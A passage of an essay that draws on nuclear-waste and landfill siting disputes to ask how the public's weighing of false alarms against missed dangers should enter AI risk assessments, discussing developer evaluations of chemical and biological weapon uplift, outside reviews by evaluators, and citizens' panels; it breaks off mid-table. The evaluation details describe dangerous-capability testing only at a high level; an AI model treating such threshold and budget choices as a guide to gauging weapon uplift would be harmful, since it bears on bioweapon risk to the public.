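The best-known evidence on payment comes from Wolfenschiessen, a Swiss village of about 2,000 people that was a candidate site for storing low- and medium-level nuclear waste. In 1993 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee surveyed 305 residents of the area, and they published the results in 1997 as *The Cost of Price Incentives*.

The interviewers first asked residents to suppose that experts had examined the site and that the Swiss parliament had decided to build there. About 51% said they would vote for the facility at a town meeting. The interviewers then repeated the question, adding that parliament would pay every resident a yearly sum. Some people heard a figure of about $2,200, others about $4,400 or $6,500. Acceptance fell to about 25%, and it was no higher among people offered the larger sums. When the interviewers raised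 the offer for those who had refused, only one person switched to accepting.

Frey and Oberholzer-Gee attribute the fall to *motivation crowding-out*. They argue that many residents first saw accepting the waste as a civic duty, because Switzerland had produced it, somebody had to take it, and their village was apparently suitable. The offer of payment led residents to consider their own interests instead, and the deal looked poor on those terms. If so, these people were the opposite of the NIMBY stereotype, since half of them would have accepted the waste without payment.

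Critics have a simpler explanation, that residents took the large payment as a sign of a large danger. Frey and Oberholzer-Gee had anticipated this and asked residents whether they saw a link between the size of the payment and the level of risk. Very few said they did, though people do not always know why they changed their minds. Other weaknesses are that no vote depended on the answers and that everyone heard the unpaid version first. Someone who had just agreed out of duty might therefore have refused the money to avoid looking greedy.

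In an actual vote in 1994, however, about three in five voters in Wolfenschiessen approved the project after the developer had offered the village several million francs a year. Payment therefore does not always destroy support. The money was for the village as a whole and the vote followed long discussion, so residents may have seen the offer as a fair return for a service rather than a bribe. The project failed because the surrounding canton, Nidwalden, voted against it in 1995 and again in 2002.

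Other evidence suggests that money at least works less well than economists expected. Kunreuther, Easterling and colleagues surveyed 1,001 Nevadans about Yucca Mountain for *Public Attitudes toward Siting a High-Level Nuclear Waste Repository in Nevada* (1990). Willingness to accept the repository depended mostly on how serious people thought the risk to future generations was and how much they trusted the Energy Department. Offers of yearly tax rebates made little difference. When researchers in Germany randomly varied the compensation attached to a new power line, payments to the community had no effect and payments to individuals lowered acceptance. *Exchange Relationships and the Environment* (2007), a study of a landfill in Santiago, Chile, reports a common view that compensation in kind, such as a park or a clinic, reduces opposition better than cash. It links people's reactions to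 social norms about what may properly be exchanged for what.

Wolsink and Devilee criticise the idea that siting only requires finding the right price and waiting to see which community takes the lowest offer. Their criticism also applies to error weights. An economist who infers the cost of a danger from the payment people demand assumes that a higher payment makes them more willing to accept the danger. In the Swiss survey it did not, so economists could not infer a price for the risk from it.

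### Volunteering with a right to withdraw

Finland, Sweden and Canada went further than Massachusetts and let communities refuse.

Finnish law has given municipalities an absolute veto over nuclear facilities since 1987. Posiva, the waste company owned by the country's nuclear power firms, studied four places and in 1999 proposed a repository in Eurajoki, which already had two reactors. The municipal council had opposed a repository but changed its position during the 1990s. Its bargain with Posiva included help paying for a new home for the elderly.

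In Sweden, the waste company SKB met angry protests when it drilled test holes in the 1970s and 1980s. In 1992 it wrote to every municipality asking for volunteers. Two in the far north, Storuman and Malå, agreed to preliminary studies but then voted against going further, Storuman by 71% in 1995 and Malå by 54% in 1997, and SKB left both. It later found two willing candidates that already had nuclear plants, Oskarshamn and Östhammar, and a national waste fund paid for them to hire their own experts. In 2009, before SKB announced its choice, it agreed with both on a package of local investment worth up to 2 billion kronor. Three quarters would go to the municipality that did not get the repository, which made it hard to call the money a bribe. SKB chose Östhammar, whose council gave its final consent eleven years later. The Swedish government can override a municipal veto in exceptional cases,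 but it never had to.

In 2010, Canada's Nuclear Waste Management Organization invited communities to volunteer as hosts. Twenty-two did, and they could withdraw at any stage. In November 2024 the organisation selected a site in north-western Ontario, with the agreement of the township of Ignace and the Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation, an Indigenous community whose territory includes the site. The Nation agreed to detailed study of the site and kept the right to judge the project under its own rules. In South Bruce, the other finalist, only 51.2% of voters had been in favour.

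| Place | Who could refuse | Votes | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yucca Mountain, United States | Nevada, unless Congress overrode it | House 306–117, Senate 60–39 (2002) | Stalled, with nothing stored |
| Massachusetts, United States | No town outright | None on a signed agreement | No plant |
| Eurajoki, Finland | The municipal council | Council 20–7 (2000), parliament 159–3 (2001) | Repository built |
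| Östhammar, Sweden | The municipal council, with rare exceptions | Council 38–7 (2020) | Under construction |
| Ignace area, Canada | The township and the Nation | 77% in Ignace's poll; the Nation voted in favour (2024) | Site chosen, licensing under way |

The pattern favours consent, but five cases are too few to prove much. Eurajoki and Östhammar had lived with reactors for decades, and many residents worked in the industry. Storuman and Malå, which had no reactors, used the same right to refuse. The right to withdraw may therefore have helped mainly by letting SKB find out early which communities were reluctant, rather than by persuading them. That is still a large advantage over Yucca Mountain, where the government spent billions before learning that the community was reluctant.

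Consent also depended on who counted as a host, which someone had to decide before anyone could vote. Ignace is about 40 kilometres from the Canadian site, and Eagle Lake First Nation went to court because the organisation had not treated it as a host.

### The Facility Siting Credo

In 1990 academics, officials and businesspeople met at a workshop in the United States to work out why siting kept failing. The result was a list of fourteen guidelines, *The Facility Siting Credo* by Kunreuther, Susskind and Aarts. The Regulatory Review's *Howard Kunreuther and the Facility Siting Credo* (2024) sets out all fourteen, which fall roughly into three groups:

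- **Process.** Let everyone affected take part, seek consensus, work to develop trust, look for volunteers, consider letting them compete, set realistic timetables and keep several options open.
- **Need and safety.** Get agreement that the status quo is unacceptable, choose the solution that best addresses the problem and guarantee strict safety standards.
- **Fairness.** Deal fully with the harm the facility does, leave the host better off, agree in advance what will happen if something goes wrong and avoid concentrating facilities in one area.

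Laws and Susskind insist that no payment may buy a lower safety standard, so compensation covers only the negative effects that remain once the facility meets the standard. They would treat a town's first expression of interest as an invitation to negotiate, because few towns will come forward if doing so looks like accepting the danger. Agreements about what happens if something goes wrong should name the events that would shut the facility down. The Credo cites two old missile silos in Idaho, which a company was able to turn into waste stores because the state had the power to close them if the risk proved too high.

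The Credo's main example is a hazardous waste plant in Alberta, Canada. Several towns competed for it, 79% of voters in the winning town were in favour, and a losing town bought a newspaper advertisement saying it should have won.

Examples chosen by the people who wrote a guideline are weak evidence for it, so *Siting Noxious Facilities* (Kunreuther, Fitzgerald and Aarts, 1993) tested the Credo on 29 attempts to site waste facilities in the United States and Canada, both successful and failed. People involved in each case filled in a questionnaire about how closely the process had followed the guidelines, and the researchers determined separately whether the attempt had succeeded. Trust between the developer and the community was important. Success was most likely when residents thought the design was appropriate and met their needs. Participation also mattered, particularly when it led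 residents to that view, and letting communities volunteer to host a facility looked promising.

The ranking is preliminary because it rests on only 29 cases. People also filled in the questionnaires after the outcome was known, and someone whose town had accepted a landfill may remember the developer as more trustworthy than someone whose town had defeated one, so trust may be partly a result of successful siting. But the finding agrees with the survey of Nevadans, who answered while the outcome was still open.

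### Risk moves to those least able to refuse

If towns can refuse a facility, it may end up where people are least able to refuse it. In 1978 a haulage contractor illegally sprayed oil containing PCBs, a group of toxic chemicals, along about 240 miles of road in North Carolina. The state decided to bury the contaminated soil in a landfill in Warren County, which was poor and mostly Black. In 1982 residents lay down in front of the lorries, and police made more than 500 arrests over several weeks, but the landfill still opened.

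The protests started the movement for *environmental justice*, which opposes the concentration of pollution in poor and minority communities. A federal study the following year found that Black people were the majority in three of the four communities around large hazardous waste landfills in the south-eastern United States. In 1987 the United Church of Christ reported in *Toxic Wastes and Race in the United States* that race predicted the location of commercial waste facilities better than income did. A follow-up twenty years later found that people of colour made up 56% of those living within three kilometres of such a facility and 30% of those living elsewhere.

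These figures do not show that anyone chose the sites because of who lived there. The legal scholar Vicki Been pointed out in the 1990s that a landfill lowers nearby house prices, so poorer people may move in afterwards. Paul Mohai and Robin Saha tested this in 2015 by following neighbourhoods over several decades. They found that facilities had mostly gone to places where minority and poor residents were already over-represented, often as white residents were leaving. Both can happen, but companies and officials evidently did put facilities where they expected the least opposition.

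Volunteering does not necessarily solve this, because poor communities have more reason to volunteer. Likewise, among Shrader-Frechette's miners, those with the fewest alternatives were the most likely to agree. In 1997 the leaders of the Skull Valley Band of Goshutes, an Indigenous community of about 120 people in Utah, leased land to power companies for storing spent fuel. They said the band needed the income and had the right to decide for itself, and they called outside opposition paternalistic. Opponents inside and outside the band replied that the companies were exploiting its poverty. Utah fought the plan, and federal officials blocked it in 2006.

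Each side had a point. Forbidding a poor community to accept an offer leaves it just as poor and removes one of its few options. But some offers take advantage of a need that should not exist. The Credo praises a landfill in Charles City, Virginia, whose operator paid the county $5 for every ton of waste, or about $1 million a year. The county used the money to cut taxes and rebuild a failing school system. Richer counties have decent schools without taking other places' waste. A government that wanted to know whether Charles City would accept the landfill freely would have to fund its schools before asking.

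The Credo partly allows for this. Its guideline on geographic fairness says that no area should have too many noxious facilities, even if its people are willing to host them, so consent is necessary but not always enough.

### Data centres

AI has its own siting disputes, over the data centres where developers train and run models. On 3 November 2026, American voters sided against data centres in nearly all of the 41 local ballot measures that CNBC counted across ten states. The news site Capital B reports in *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026) that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. It also reports that opponents cite electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

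The older patterns have reappeared with data centres. These voters have a reasonable complaint if their electricity bills rise, whatever they think of AI, though developers may accuse them of wanting AI without the buildings it needs. If most towns refuse data centres, developers may build them in places with less power to refuse. Residents of Boxtown, a mostly Black neighbourhood in Memphis, have objected since 2024 to the gas turbines that Elon Musk's company xAI installed nearby to power a data centre.

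These votes were about the local burdens of a building. They provide almost no evidence of how people weigh a false alarm against a missed danger, because living next to a data centre does not make anyone more likely to be harmed by the models inside it. A hospital a thousand miles away is just as exposed to an attacker who uses one of those models. A town that refuses a data centre also does not stop a model, because the developer can train it elsewhere.

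If enough towns refused data centres, developers would have less computing power and might build dangerous models more slowly, which some voters may have wanted. But a data centre can run harmless models as well as dangerous ones, so blocking it delays both and is an imprecise way to set a danger threshold.

### What carries over to AI models

An AI model has no host community. Östhammar's council could speak for the people most at risk because they all lived in one place and had already elected it. The patients, bank customers and householders whom an AI-assisted attack might harm share no council, and most of them do not know they are at risk. A dispute like Canada's over who counted as a host would have no natural limit in the case of AI, since almost everyone could claim to be one.

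A community also cannot escape the risks of AI by refusing it alone. When Malå voted no, SKB left and the risk left with it. But a country that bans a model still faces foreign attackers who use it, so the ban protects the country only if every other country refuses the model too.

Nuclear waste and AI also differ in what happens if nobody agrees to accept the risk. Spent fuel already exists and will stay dangerous wherever it is, so a country that never finds a host still has to store it, in a worse place. A developer can leave a model unreleased, although a rival may build a similar one. The argument that somebody must take the risk is therefore much weaker for AI, and a developer that relies on it has to show why the model is needed now.

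Nevada could hold up the Yucca Mountain repository for decades because the government needed the state's water and a licence. The case is usually told as a warning that imposing a risk on people fails, but that lesson is the least likely to hold for AI, because a developer needs nothing from the people it exposes. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days after deciding that its own safeguards were good enough. Since AI risks are easy to impose, a lack of organised resistance to a release doesn't show that people have accepted it.

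Several lessons about the order of decisions still apply to AI, because they do not depend on geography. In the cases that went well, officials set the safety standard before anyone discussed payment, and communities could not trade it away. Legislators could likewise set a danger threshold before a developer has a profitable model ready to release. Communities also committed in stages, with new information at each one, whereas a developer that publishes a model for anyone to download has skipped to the last stage. If the model stays on the developer's own computers, an agreement like the one in Idaho can name events that would force the company to switch it off.

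The Swedish practice of paying communities to hire their own experts would also carry over to AI. Associations of hospitals or banks could use such funds to test a model themselves, which would give them grounds to trust the developer or refuse to. The evidence from Nevada and the 29 sitings suggests that this might do more to increase acceptance than offering them money for the risk.

Volunteering is harder to apply to AI. A developer can let willing customers try a model first, as OpenAI did with Astra's most advanced cyber abilities. But Eurajoki took on a risk so that the rest of Finland would not have to. Testers cannot do the same, because a wide release would still expose other people to the model's risks.

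## Value choices inside risk assessments: disclose them or defer to someone's values

The Swedish waste fund let municipalities hire experts to check what the waste company told them, but people who want to know how dangerous an AI model is usually have only the developer's assessment. Before that assessment reports that a model falls below some threshold, the testers have made many small choices, each of which made a false alarm or a missed danger more likely. A legislature could set the relative weights of these two errors by law and still leave those choices to whoever writes the assessment.

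### How Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos 5.1

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a report on the model's abilities and risks, uses two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help someone with basic scientific training make and use a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new one. Anthropic treated Mythos 5.1 as having reached CB-1 but concluded it had not reached CB-2.

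The wording of CB-2 was itself a choice. *CB Threat Models*, a summary of an earlier version, describes a model that could significantly help expert-backed teams make weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for novel weapons. The September wording sets a lower bar for destruction but requires the model to replace a scarce expert, not just help a team. In June Anthropic had written that its previous model, Mythos 5, could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" without safeguards. Such a model could provide enough help to meet the older wording but not the newer one.

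Testers also had to decide how many resources to give the model. In one test, built with the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics, Mythos 5.1 had to predict how well various RNA sequences would perform and then design better ones. It had eight attempts, each limited to two hours of tool use and a million tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside commentary, prices those tokens at $50 and estimates that the human participants had two to ten times the model's resources. A low budget makes a missed danger more likely, since a well-funded attacker could spend far more. Anthropic also ran a longer version, with two million tokens and graded examples of earlier attempts, and the model improved on every measure.

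The pass mark also mattered, because one of the eight attempts at the prediction task beat the best human participant, while Anthropic's higher benchmark requires the average attempt to do so. The average measures how reliable the model is, but an attacker who can check the results may care more about its best attempt.

The evidence from human experts was mixed. Two of the three chemistry experts rated the model's help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, and the third gave it 0 out of 4. In another exercise, biologists planned how to protect crops from an engineered disease with the model's help. Graders could not reliably tell the plans of plant-disease specialists from those of other biologists, and seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model. Anthropic agreed that the non-specialists had largely made up for their lack of expertise, but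 noted that specialists still caught technical problems the model missed. It decided that the model did not meet CB-2 because its original ideas were weak, its strategic judgement was poor and its advice was badly calibrated. Someone more worried about missed dangers could have concluded from the same results that the model was already replacing some specialists.

Other choices in the assessment pointed in both directions:

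| Anthropic's choice | Error it makes more likely |
|---|---|
| Testing a version of the model trained without refusals | False alarm |
| Setting the pass mark for a virology test at the average expert's score of 0.221 (the model scored 0.58) | False alarm |
| Requiring success with all ten pathogens before a test of evading DNA screening counts as even a "low concern" (the model succeeded with one) | Missed danger |
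| Calling a high score for running influence campaigns inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated | Missed danger |
| Giving the model stricter biological safeguards than weaker models, although it was below CB-2 | False alarm |

Nobody can add up these rows and say which error the assessment favours overall. The outside commentary agreed with the CB-2 verdict. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the same verdict on the next model but wanted to know what result would have crossed the threshold. In one exercise with Mythos 5.2, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed without the model, and that was not enough to cross it. An outsider who does not know where Anthropic's threshold lies cannot infer how it weighs false alarms against missed dangers.

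### Reporting probabilities and leaving out the verdict

Jeffrey thought scientists should report probabilities and let others decide what to do. The philosopher Gregor Betz adds that scientists who are unsure of a probability should weaken their claim until nobody could reasonably dispute it. Evaluators who cannot defend a figure of 5% can report a range of 2% to 10%. If they cannot defend the range, they can say they have not ruled out serious harm.

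This neutral reporting is attractive because it gives all readers the same information and leaves the weights to whoever is entitled to set them. Firmer wording can take that choice away. In August Anthropic publicly reported that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", the point at which its policy counts the acceleration as dramatic. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that the private version of the report gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. A reader who considers a missed danger 99 times as bad as a false alarm would want to know about that possibility.

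Douglas objects that hedging comes too late, because choices such as the token budget have already affected the estimate. Betz can reply that assessors should widen the range to allow for those choices. If a larger budget might have doubled the estimated danger, the range could run from 2% to 20%. But widening the range makes the report less useful. A range of 0.1% to 40% includes the danger thresholds of both someone with weights of 1 to 4 and someone with weights of 1 to 99, so neither could use it to decide what to do. That range may be an honest account of what anyone knows, but the developer must still decide whether to release the model, and the assessors' best guess might have helped.

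### Making the choices and disclosing them

Douglas and the philosopher Kevin Elliott would let assessors make value judgements as long as they are open about them. Elliott and Daniel McKaughan want scientists to make *backtracking* possible, so that non-experts can see how values influenced a result and how the result might have differed under other values. Readers then get a usable verdict and the means to challenge it. The outside commentary could criticise the token budget only because Anthropic had published it.

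Schroeder doubts that disclosure works for complicated research. The Global Burden of Disease Study, published in 1996, reported that psychiatric conditions caused 10.5% of the world's burden of disease. That figure depended on counting future losses of health for less than present ones, and losses in the middle years of life for more than those of infants and the elderly. Without these two value judgements, it falls to 5.6%. The researchers published that comparison, but Schroeder counts more than ten value choices that noticeably affected the study's results. Ten choices with only two options each can combine in 1,024 ways, and a non-expert could not work out how they interact, even with a full list of them.

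Disclosing value choices can also reduce trust that an assessment deserves. Some conclusions would be the same under any reasonable values, but outsiders often cannot tell which. When they cannot, learning that values influenced a report gives them a reason to doubt all of it, including the sound parts.

McKaughan and Elliott think backtracking will often be possible in the cases they consider, and assessors can make it easier by saying what would reverse their conclusion. For a model with a 5% chance of being dangerous, they need only say that the decision changes when a missed danger is 19 times as bad as a false alarm. This works well for the final weights but much less well for the choices behind the 5%, because testers would have to repeat their work with other budgets and pass marks to find out how much those choices mattered.

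### Using the public's values

If assessors used democratic values, as Schroeder proposes, citizens would only need to trust the procedure that produced those values, rather than trace each choice.

The main difficulty with deferring to the public's values is finding out what they are. Boulicault and Schroeder (2021), in *Public Trust in Science*, accept that this would take a lot of work, and that it is hard to say which public should count when research matters in many countries. The public also has no settled opinion on most technical choices, and no pollster has asked citizens whether to judge a model by its best attempt or its average attempt.

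Knowing the public's values even roughly would still settle many of these choices. If citizens consider a missed danger 99 times as bad as a false alarm, testers have good reason to count the best attempt and allow a generous budget, even though nobody voted on either. Deferring to the public is therefore practical, but only if someone other than the assessor establishes the ratio, because a developer that worded its own poll could defer to the public and still get the answer it wanted.

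### Asserting only what would satisfy everyone

Stephen John, another philosopher, notes that scientists address many audiences at once and cannot know how much evidence each one requires. He proposes that in public they should assert only claims that meet a fixed standard, high enough to satisfy nearly everyone. Readers could then rely on what scientists told them without studying their methods or guessing at their politics. If assessors who worked this way announced that a model could design a new pathogen, even people who usually dismiss such warnings would have reason to listen.

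John's rule would require scientists to keep quiet about much that people need to know. Boulicault and Schroeder give the example of a substance that is 70% likely to be a serious carcinogen, which is reason enough to avoid it but too uncertain for scientists to report. John suggests that they could pass on such findings unofficially, though he admits that this would be complicated in practice, partly because people might confuse official statements with unofficial ones. It would also resemble the arrangement Brinsa criticises, in which only a few people with access learn how uncertain a finding is.

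Requiring strong evidence before asserting a danger can lead people to underestimate it. In 2007 the UN's climate panel projected that sea levels would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. It left out any future acceleration of ice flow in Greenland and Antarctica because it did not think the evidence could support a figure. The panel stated this openly, but a town that built its sea wall to fit the published range would have planned as if faster ice flow would add nothing.

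*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* identifies a similar bias in thresholds like CB-2. Developers cannot ethically test whether a model leads to a working weapon, so assessors must infer this from tests of separate steps. They need evidence about the whole process to conclude that a model has crossed the threshold, but one missing step is enough to conclude that it hasn't. Suppose a weapon requires five abilities, and assessors are 90% sure that the model has each one. If these judgements are independent, there is a 59% chance that it has all five. Assessors who required 95% certainty would report that the model had not been shown to cross the threshold, even though it probably had crossed it.

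Whether a high standard of proof leads to missed dangers depends on what happens when assessors establish nothing. If a developer may release a model unless somebody shows that it is dangerous, a high standard favours release. If the developer must first show that the model is safe, the same standard favours false alarms. If reasonable people consider a missed danger anywhere from 4 to 99 times as bad as a false alarm, an assessor who recommends only what all of them would accept has nothing to recommend when the chance of danger is between 1% and 20%, which is when people most need advice.

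Anthropic reduced the problem for Mythos 5.1 by adding safeguards without concluding that the model had reached CB-2, but it did so at its own discretion. The article on warning levels proposes that developers commit in advance to intermediate triggers based on measurable signs, such as how much human correction a model needs. Assessors could then keep a high standard for the most serious finding, but would still have to act on weaker evidence.

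### Four reports on the same 5% risk

Suppose evaluators estimate a 5% chance that a model would cause serious harm, with a plausible range of 2% to 10%. They would personally use weights of 1 to 99, while a sound survey puts the public's weights at 1 to 9. Their report might contain any of these sentences:

| Model of assessment | Sentence in the report |
|---|---|
| Neutral reporting | "We estimate a 5% chance that this model would cause serious harm, and reasonable assumptions give figures from 2% to 10%." |
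| Transparency | "We advise against release because we consider a missed danger 99 times as bad as a false alarm; at any ratio below 19, we would advise the opposite." |
| Deference to the public | "The public considers a missed danger nine times as bad as a false alarm, and by that standard this model is safe enough to release." |
| Fixed high standards | "We have not established that this model is dangerous or that it is safe." |

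All four sentences are honest. An official would probably hold the model back after reading the assessors' own verdict and release it after reading the one based on the public's values. After reading the neutral sentence, the official would have to decide how to weigh false alarms against missed dangers. After the sentence based on high standards, the outcome would depend on the legal rule for models whose danger is unproven.

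Boulicault and Schroeder compare the last two models, both of which prevent an assessor's personal values from affecting the result. Under John's, readers can easily find out what standard of evidence the assessors used, but not how it compares with what the public would want. Under Schroeder's, readers know that the evidence meets the public's standard, but may have to study the report closely to learn what that standard was.

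They tentatively suggest combining the two models. Scientists would use high standards when little depends on the answer, as with discovering another moon of Jupiter, and the public's values when a lot does, as with lethal toxins. For cases in between, they think it matters most that all scientists follow the same convention. An AI model that might help people make biological weapons is clearly a high-stakes case, like lethal toxins, so on this view its assessors should use the public's values.

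### When the assessor is the developer

Transparency is too weak when the developer profits from release. Schroeder points out that medical schools and journals once thought disclosing conflicts of interest was enough, but that more of them now ban serious conflicts, because knowing about a conflict does little to help a reader interpret a study. Fixed high standards are worse if they apply only to claims of danger, because the developer would benefit whenever its own tests were inconclusive. Neutral reporting is better, but the developer would still choose the tests that produced the figures.

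Deferring to someone else's values therefore suits a developer best, at least for the choices that affect the verdict most. Someone else would set the relative weights of false alarms and missed dangers, and the developer would have to show that its budgets and pass marks fit those weights. It should also report its results neutrally, giving both the best attempt and the average one, so that readers with other values can use them. Until there is a reliable account of the public's weights, the developer could state its verdict at several ratios.

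Outside assessors can do some of the checking that the public cannot. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's February argument that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no", a mistake that someone reading only Anthropic's report could not easily have found. It also found that the survey was weak evidence even without the mistake, and it accepted the conclusion only because other evidence had appeared since.

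But the developer may control what outsiders can publish. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, though it did neither. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. That may be a good reason, but readers cannot check METR's judgement against the missing evidence and have to trust it.

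Outside assessors also disagree with one another. Anthropic concluded in August that AI had not yet dramatically accelerated its research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. After reading METR's published findings, Cotra went further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), concluding that Anthropic appeared to have crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

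Such differences can be useful. Schroeder notes that when scientists with widely varying values reach the same conclusion, a reader can be fairly confident that some of them share her values. The CB-2 verdict on Mythos 5.1 partly meets this condition, since both Anthropic, which gains from release, and the outside commentary accepted it. But the commentary relied on what Anthropic had published, and it objects that no third party had independently assessed the model's chemical and biological risks before release.

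Independent assessors make neutral reporting and transparency more workable because they can examine the developer's choices without sharing its interest in release. But they have no more right than the developer to decide for everyone else how to weigh false alarms against missed dangers, so they too should use the public's values when judging whether a model is safe enough to release.

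## What a legitimate procedure would have to contain

Assessors can use the public's weights only if somebody has found out what they are, and people who dislike those weights will want to know why they should accept them. Health services have faced the same problem for decades, because money spent on one patient's drug is not available for another's and people disagree about who should come first.

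### Tests of a fair procedure

The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin devised an approach to rationing called *accountability for reasonableness*. Its premise, according to *Does accountability for reasonableness work?*, is that people can agree on a fair process more easily than on principles. *Priority setting in developing countries health care institutions*, which concerns a Ugandan hospital, sets out four conditions. A decision must rest on reasons that fair-minded people can accept as relevant. The decision-makers must publish the decision and those reasons. People must be able to challenge the decision and get it revised. Someone must enforce these three conditions.

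A patient in a badly protected hospital could accept "a delay would hold up cancer research" as a relevant reason for releasing a model, even if she thought it too weak. *From General Principles to Procedural Values* compares this to accepting a not-guilty verdict from a fair trial while still disagreeing with it. But nobody could expect her to accept "a delay would spoil our share sale" as a relevant reason.

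But the four conditions do not settle who should decide. A developer could publish its reasons, hear appeals and hire an auditor, and still choose the error weights itself. In 2000 the psychologists Gene Rowe and Lynn Frewer proposed criteria that help to address this. They wanted participants to represent the affected public, be independent of the organisers, join early and have a real influence on the result. Participants also needed a clear task and enough time, information and access to experts to do it.

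The US National Research Council added that the public should help decide what experts study. Its report, *Understanding Risk*, edited by Stern and Fineberg (1996), came from a 17-member committee that included Shrader-Frechette and Slovic and was funded by federal agencies and industry bodies. The committee distinguished analysis, which answers factual questions by rigorous methods, from deliberation, in which people weigh evidence and try to persuade one another. The National Academies' *Deliberation* chapter explains that studies of Yucca Mountain concentrated on health and left out the effects on the local economy, which also mattered to Nevadans. The committee therefore wanted to involve affected people before the analysis began. It admitted that little was known systematically about which methods worked, partly because agencies rarely reported their results.

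### Shrader-Frechette's reforms

Shrader-Frechette calls her position *scientific proceduralism*. In her view, a judgement about risk is objective if it survives criticism from both scientists and the people affected, and if someone checks the experts' predictions against events.

Shrader-Frechette illustrates the need for checking with a well-known American study of nuclear reactor safety. Thirty experts estimated how often sixty components would fail. On average, the highest estimate for a component was about 168,000 times the lowest. A Dutch group later compared some of the study's figures with operating records for seven reactor subsystems. All the recorded values fell outside ranges that were supposed to have a 90% chance of containing them. Shrader-Frechette would give more weight to experts with better track records, because weather forecasters have shown that people can learn to estimate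 probabilities well. Nobody can test an estimate of a rare catastrophe this way, but AI evaluators could predict how soon outsiders will break a safeguard and then see whether they were right. Accuracy on such questions would not guarantee accuracy about catastrophes, but it would be better evidence than reputation.

She also wants several analyses of the same hazard, each using different ethical weights, so that the public or its representatives can choose among them. Economists who tried this found that nuclear power failed a test of total welfare. Under a rule favouring the worst-off, the result depended on how they treated compensation and future generations.

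Suppose a new airport's benefits exceed its measured costs by $1 million a year, but 50,000 nearby families would suffer noise and extra danger. If each family's burden is equivalent to losing $20 a year, the gain disappears. People may find it easier to compare that burden with a $20 loss than to judge whether the airport is a good idea.

Shrader-Frechette would start with negotiation, using public money to give citizens the same access to experts and lawyers as industry. If the parties would not cooperate, she would have a representative body hear rival assessments, with scientists defending different technical positions and other advocates defending different values. Her precedent is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where a board of citizens reviewed the safety rules for research on recombinant DNA in the 1970s. The city council unanimously approved its recommendations, which let the research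 go ahead with extra precautions.

These hearings would have to cover the standards as well as individual projects. In American nuclear licensing, objectors could ask whether a plant would meet the radiation limits but could not challenge the limits themselves. In *Evaluating the Expertise of Experts* (1995), Shrader-Frechette proposes that the public also help choose default rules for handling uncertainty, including which error the assessors should try hardest to avoid. Scientists would still make the scientific judgements. She concedes that all this would be expensive, and she leaves others to work out many details of who should take part.

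### What citizens' panels have changed

Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the National Health Service on which treatments to pay for, set up a Citizens Council in 2002. *NICE and Fair?* reports that NICE said it had "no particular legitimacy" to determine the values of the people the service treats. The council, whose members were meant to represent the British public, answered specific ethical questions and helped shape 13 principles that NICE published in 2005. *Priority Setting in Health Care* says that accountability for reasonableness influenced how NICE handled such judgements.

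NICE did not always follow the council. The council thought people in desperate, exceptional circumstances should sometimes get more help than a calculation of costs and benefits would justify. NICE declined to make this a general rule, explaining that other patients would then go without treatment. A public body can reasonably reject advice if it gives a reason like this. A greater problem was that the council depended on NICE's continuing interest. *Public values and plurality in health priority setting* found no evidence that it had met since 2015. NICE has since consulted the public in other ways. In 2023, 55 people attended five workshops over four weeks to discuss how NICE should choose topics (Murray and Shah, 2025, *Focusing On What Matters Most*).

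Denmark's consensus conferences had more direct access to politicians. A panel of about fifteen lay people studied a technology, questioned experts in public and wrote a report. After a conference on food irradiation in 1989, the Danish parliament decided to allow irradiation only for dried spices. Parliament might have decided the same without the panel, but the panel had at least addressed a question parliament was about to settle.

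Companies and governments have also asked the public about AI:

| Exercise | Participants | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans, chosen to resemble the population | What rules should a chatbot follow? | An experimental model, and later one new principle for Claude |
| People's Panel on AI, Britain, 2023 | 11 people drawn by lot | What should happen next with AI? | Recommendations without formal force |
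| Belgian citizens' panel, 2024 | 60 people drawn by lot | How should the EU approach AI? | Advice to the Belgian government |
| OpenAI's consultation on its Model Spec, 2025 | About 1,000 people worldwide | How should its models behave? | Some changes to the company's rules |

The companies' exercises show that public input can change a model's behaviour, but the companies chose the questions and decided which answers to adopt. None of the four exercises included a question about how many false alarms people would accept to prevent one missed danger.

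Proposals for setting AI thresholds are vague about the public's role. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to define risk thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including their home governments where appropriate. That leaves each company to decide whom to trust. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* lists setting risk criteria as an unsolved problem, but leaves out consultation to keep its scope manageable. Koessler and colleagues would let regulators consult the public on risk limits, but do not describe a procedure in detail.

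### A procedure for the 5% case

A government could start with an imaginary model, so that no company's release depended on the answer. Suppose outside assessors give it a 5% chance of enabling an attack that would kill 10,000 people, with a plausible range of 2% to 10%. If the model is safe, a three-month delay will cost 300 lives. Three teams then analyse the same facts using different weights:

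| Weights (false alarm to missed danger) | Danger threshold | Decision at 2% | Decision at 5% | Decision at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 20% | Release | Release | Release |
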